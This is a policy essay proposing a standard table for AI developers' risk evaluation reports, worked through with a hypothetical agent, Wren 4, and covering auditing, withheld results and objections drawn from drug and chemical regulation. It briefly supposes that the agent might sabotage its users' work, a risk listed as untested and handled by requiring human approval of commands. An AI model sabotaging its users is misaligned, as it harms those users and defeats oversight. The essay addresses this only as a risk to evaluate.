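Suppose Northmoor is about to release Wren 4, an agent that can run commands on customers' computers, on 1 February 2027. Its press office has drafted this summary:

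> We tested Wren 4 extensively under our safety framework. It fell well short of our threshold for cyberattacks and cannot automate AI research. We found no evidence that it is more persuasive than a professional campaigner or that it would sabotage its users' work. Strong filters prevent misuse for weapons. Overall risk is low.

The testing team then completes the table.

| Risk | Status | Model version | Reason | Decided by | Evidence | Effect on the conclusion | Revisit by |
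|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | *Assessed, at or above threshold* | Release version, filters off | The score passed the threshold | Head of biology testing | 71 of 100 questions; threshold 60 | Release only with biology filters on | 1 August 2027, or before any change to the filters |
| Cyberattacks | *Assessed, below threshold* | Release version, filters off | The score and its upper limit are both under the threshold | Head of security testing | 6 of 80 tasks (7.5%), upper limit 14%; threshold 20 tasks (25%); the test flagged all 15 models trained to attack networks | The summary may say "below threshold" for this risk | 1 August 2027, or before Wren 4 gets new tools |
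| Manipulation | *Assessed, inconclusive* | Release version, safeguards off | Too few volunteers | Head of social testing; a colleague preferred "below threshold" | 18 of 60 people changed their minds after talking to Wren 4, and 12 of 60 after reading a leaflet: 10 points, interval −5 to 25, margin 15 | No overall rating; no use in political campaigns | 1 May 2027, after a larger study |
| Sabotage by the model | *Not assessed* | None | The test environment was not ready, and Wren 3 had no tools to test | Chief safety officer | None | No overall rating; a person must approve every command | 1 March 2027 |
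| Nuclear weapons | *Assessed, result withheld* | Release version, filters off | The questions draw on classified information; Northmoor chose to withhold the result before testing | Chief safety officer | A government institute has the result, and its statement is in the report | No overall rating or public claim about the threshold; nuclear filters stay on | 1 August 2027 |
| Automation of AI research | *Carried over* | Version of 4 January | Northmoor trained the model for two more weeks after the full test | Head of research testing | Earlier version: 4 of 40 projects, threshold 20. On 200 short tasks, it solved 84 and the release version 80: −2 points, interval −12 to 8, margin 10 | The summary must mention the earlier version | 1 April 2027, or after further training |
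| Customers retraining the model to remove its safeguards | *Not applicable* | Release version | Northmoor neither offers retraining nor lets anyone download the model | Head of product security | Access settings, checked on 20 January | None while access stays the same | 1 August 2027, or before Northmoor offers either |

The press office has to rewrite its summary:

> Wren 4 reached our threshold for help with known biological weapons, so we are releasing it only with filters that block such requests. It was below our threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version was below our threshold for automating AI research, and we rely on that result. Our manipulation test was inconclusive. We have not assessed sabotage, so a person must approve every command that Wren 4 runs. We are withholding our result on nuclear weapons. The government's AI institute has seen that result and considers our safeguards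 adequate. We give no overall rating.

The new version is about 40 words longer. The scores in the first draft were correct, but it left out the most important finding, that Wren 4 had reached the biology threshold. It also reported "no evidence" of sabotage, which was true only because nobody had looked for it.

The cyber result is the only one in the table that supports a plain negative claim about the release version. If the 80 tasks are independent, Wren 4's true success rate is probably no higher than 14%, well under the 25% threshold. The test flagged 15 out of 15 dangerous models, so it probably misses no more than 18% of dangerous models in general. If the chance that Wren 4 was dangerous was 20% before the test, it is now about 4% or less, assuming that the test raises no false alarms.

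High scores need a range as well. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a range of 74% to 89%. The same method gives a range of 61% to 79% for Wren 4's biology score, and the bottom of that range is just above the 60% threshold.

For manipulation, the table gives readers more than the label alone would. *Inconclusive assessment*, guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), reserves "inconclusive" for cases where assessors can't narrow the probability at all. Under the guidance, they should then describe the main uncertainties, mention how to get better data and avoid language that suggests they know more. Northmoor does know slightly more, since its study makes a difference above 25 points unlikely. It can also work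 out how large a better study needs to be. If the difference stayed at 10 points, bringing the top of the interval below 15 would take about 570 people in each group.

A real report would add a row for biological weapons with the filters on, and that row would need its own test.

### Who could check the table

Northmoor could invent entries, so outsiders need a way to compare them with something it can't easily change. Three checks would cover most of the table.

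The first is a sealed advance list, like the lockbox suggested for trial protocols. Before testing, Northmoor gives a government institute a list of the seven risks, the planned tests, the thresholds and its decision to withhold the nuclear result. The institute opens the list on the day of release. The list would reveal a missing row, a changed threshold or a late decision to withhold a result, but not whether staff ran the tests.

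For that, an auditor has to compare the table with Northmoor's internal test logs. The auditor looks for the computer run behind each score in the table, and also checks that the report accounts for every test of Wren 4 in the logs. The second check would reveal a sabotage test that somebody ran and then reported as *not assessed*.

Checking only a sample of the logs can miss omitted runs. Suppose the logs contain 400 test runs and Northmoor has left 20 out of its report. An auditor who checks 60 runs at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the omitted runs. If Northmoor has hidden only one bad run, the chance falls to 15%. A program should therefore match all 400 runs to the report by identification number, and the auditor should read a sample in detail.

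Staff might also run a test outside the logged system or hire a contractor to do it, so the auditor should check invoices and computing bills. A determined company could falsify the logs. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. The best protection is for the auditor to rerun a few tests on the model that customers use.

An auditor without security clearance can't check the nuclear row, so a government institute has to vouch for it. Its statement might be:

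> We have seen the full result of the nuclear test that Northmoor registered, run on the release version of Wren 4. Before testing, Northmoor decided to withhold the result. We consider its safeguards adequate for that result.

This works only if Northmoor keeps the nuclear filters on regardless of the result. If it used them only after a bad score, anyone could work out the score from the filters. ISED also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. An institute that helped design the nuclear test should say so, because it is partly judging its own work. Readers still have to trust the institute, but that is better than trusting only the company selling the model.

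### Objections to the rule

#### A public list of untested risks could help attackers

An attacker who reads that nobody has tested Wren 4 for sabotage learns that Northmoor doesn't know what a test would show. This doesn't teach the attacker how to do anything, and the attacker could have tried the model anyway. The bank, which is less likely to run its own tests, learns that it shouldn't let Wren 4 work unsupervised.

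The objection is stronger for gaps in safeguards. Publishing "We have not tested our filters against requests in Welsh" would show attackers where to start. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Northmoor could likewise publish a broader row, "attacks on our filters, some languages not assessed", and give the institute the names of the languages. If even the broader row would be dangerous, Northmoor should close the gap before release.

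#### It will slow releases and lengthen reports that nobody reads

Developers may enter *not assessed*, so the rule doesn't require them to run any test before launch. A completed table should fit on two or three pages, which is short compared with a 319-page system card. Since 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has similarly required companies to add a summary of at most two pages if their risk section is longer than 15 pages.

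Developers may still not follow the rule. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that documentation filled in by hand duplicates work and has not been widely adopted. Their format draws on existing databases and accepts partial entries. In the results they collected, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

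Northmoor could likewise have software copy versions, scores and dates from its logs, so that staff write only the reasons and effects. But the rule can't allow partial entries, because its purpose is to prevent blanks. That is a good reason to limit it to eight fields and to serious risks.

We don't know whether customers would read the table. The European inspectors found that chemical suppliers had passed on their safety data sheets in 96% of cases, but that doesn't show anyone read them.

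#### "Not assessed" will become boilerplate

Readers can learn almost nothing from a form even when it has no blanks, and this has happened in chemical reporting. ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria* shows what one supplier told the European Chemicals Agency about a substance. All 34 hazard entries, from explosions to damage to the ozone layer, give "Data lacking" as the reason for no classification.

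Drug companies have more experience with listing gaps. In Japan and the EU, they must keep a risk management plan for each new drug, with a category for important missing information, such as how the drug affects people with liver disease. In *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka (2025) followed 38 drugs approved in Japan in 2014. Eight years later, 52 of the original 59 items of missing information were still listed. The researchers note that such items should disappear if companies' follow-up plans are working well.

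Drug companies don't always plan extra work to fill the gaps they list. *Important missing information in Japan's risk management plans* (Kameyama, Ide and Maeda, 2026) examined 199 items of missing information. Companies had specified additional safety monitoring or studies for 69% of them, but for only 4 of the 12 items about older patients. The study left out plans that companies had recently revised or ended, so it may not represent all drugs.

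The EU changed its rules in 2017 to make these lists shorter and more useful. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module V* (2017), a lack of data counts as a safety concern only if the company has a scientific reason to think the drug might behave differently in the people nobody studied. The company should review its list when the drug's licence comes up for renewal after five years, and again after about eight or nine.

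Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Management Plans*, describe how the drug company Janssen, where they worked, applied the new rules. The earlier rules had often produced long lists of concerns, many of which needed no active management. Under the new rules, the lists for most of Janssen's drugs became substantially shorter. The researchers consider this an improvement, though a company has an interest in listing fewer concerns.

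AI developers should copy the EU's requirement for a reason and a review date, but not all of its rules on removal. A European drug company may remove a gap from its list if no feasible study could fill it. In AI, serious risks that nobody knows how to test are among the risks customers most need to know about. Gaps can also disappear from the published information when a drug's risk management plan ends. *Current situation and issues regarding termination of risk management plans in Japan* found that, of 69 drugs whose plans had ended, 11 had important missing information that the package insert didn't list. Each row should therefore stay in the table as long as anyone can use the model, even if the row's status changes.

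A review date also needs a consequence, because otherwise staff could just postpone it. For example, if Northmoor hasn't tested Wren 4 for sabotage by 1 March, it could lose the right to sell the model to new customers until it does.

#### Admitting a gap creates legal liability

A customer harmed by Wren 4 could quote the sabotage row in court, but leaving out the row also carries legal risks. In 2021 a US appeals court revived part of a lawsuit by investors who alleged that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reported no material changes to its risks after discovering a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+. A risk report isn't a financial filing, but Northmoor would also be in a weak position if it had called overall risk low and its own emails showed that nobody had tested for sabotage. A dated row with a reason and a restriction is better evidence that Northmoor took care.

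The row could still expose Northmoor to liability if the law required the missing test. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by extending the EU Code's protection for incident reports to these rows, so that completing one honestly doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. The protection should cover only the statement. A developer that released a dangerous model without testing it should still be liable for the harm.

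#### Developers will shorten the list or test less

A company that has to fill in a row for every risk it lists has a reason to list fewer risks. Chemical suppliers can't shorten their list, because the regulation fixes the ten health hazards it must cover. A core set of risks, like medicine's core outcome sets, would fix a list for AI companies too. Any risk in the previous model's table should also appear in the next model's table.

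The labels could also reduce testing, because an honest *not assessed* protects a developer from the suspicion that it is hiding something. Suppose a sabotage test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of a bad result, which would bring restrictions that cost $20 million in lost sales. Testing then costs $6 million on average. Skipping the test costs nothing if the developer can write *not assessed* and sell the model freely, but it costs $20 million if an untested risk brings the same restrictions as a bad result. Testing would still be cheaper if the restrictions cost a third as much.

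Developers could still merge several risks into one vague row, such as "misuse", and run an easy test for it. Whoever writes the core set therefore has to name the risks narrowly and update the set as models gain new abilities.

#### No list covers unknown risks

This is true, and a full table may make readers too confident that nothing is missing. Safety data sheets partly address this, since suppliers must also provide relevant information on hazards outside the standard classes. An AI table could end with a row for "risks not on this list" that describes the search for them instead of giving a status. Northmoor might write that six people spent 200 hours giving Wren 4 varied work and found one unexpected ability.

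A row for unforeseen risks can never be marked *below threshold*, because nobody can set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of. If a new risk appears after release, the developer should add a dated row for it.

### A minimum version and a full version

A small company, or a large one releasing a minor update, could start with five fields: risk, status, model version, reason and effect on the conclusion. If it reported a result as below threshold, it would still need to give the threshold, the result's upper limit and evidence that the test detects dangerous models. The full version has all eight fields and the three outside checks.

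Nobody appears to have measured how long this would take. The table gives rough estimates in working hours for a report with ten risks, excluding time spent on the tests.

| Task | Minimum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of risks | 2 | 20, including test plans and thresholds |
| Fill in ten rows | 5 | 60 |
| Have a second person check them | 3 | 20 |
| Check the summary against the table | 2 | 4 |
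| Compare the table with the test logs | None | 80, mostly by the auditor |
| Review a withheld result | None | 30, by the institute |
| Total | 12 | 214 |

The minimum version would take one person about a day and a half. The full version would take more than five working weeks, spread over several people and three organisations. Even if the full version took three times as long as estimated, it would take less than 3% of the almost 24,000 laboratory hours set aside for the biology trial with 153 novices.

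The minimum version takes little enough work to use for every release, but readers would have to take the developer's word for each entry. The full version makes most sense for a developer's most capable model, and for any model with a risk at or above its threshold or a result withheld. A developer that releases five models a year and uses the full version for two of them would need about 460 hours in total. Later years would take less time because the developer could reuse much of the list and many of the test plans.
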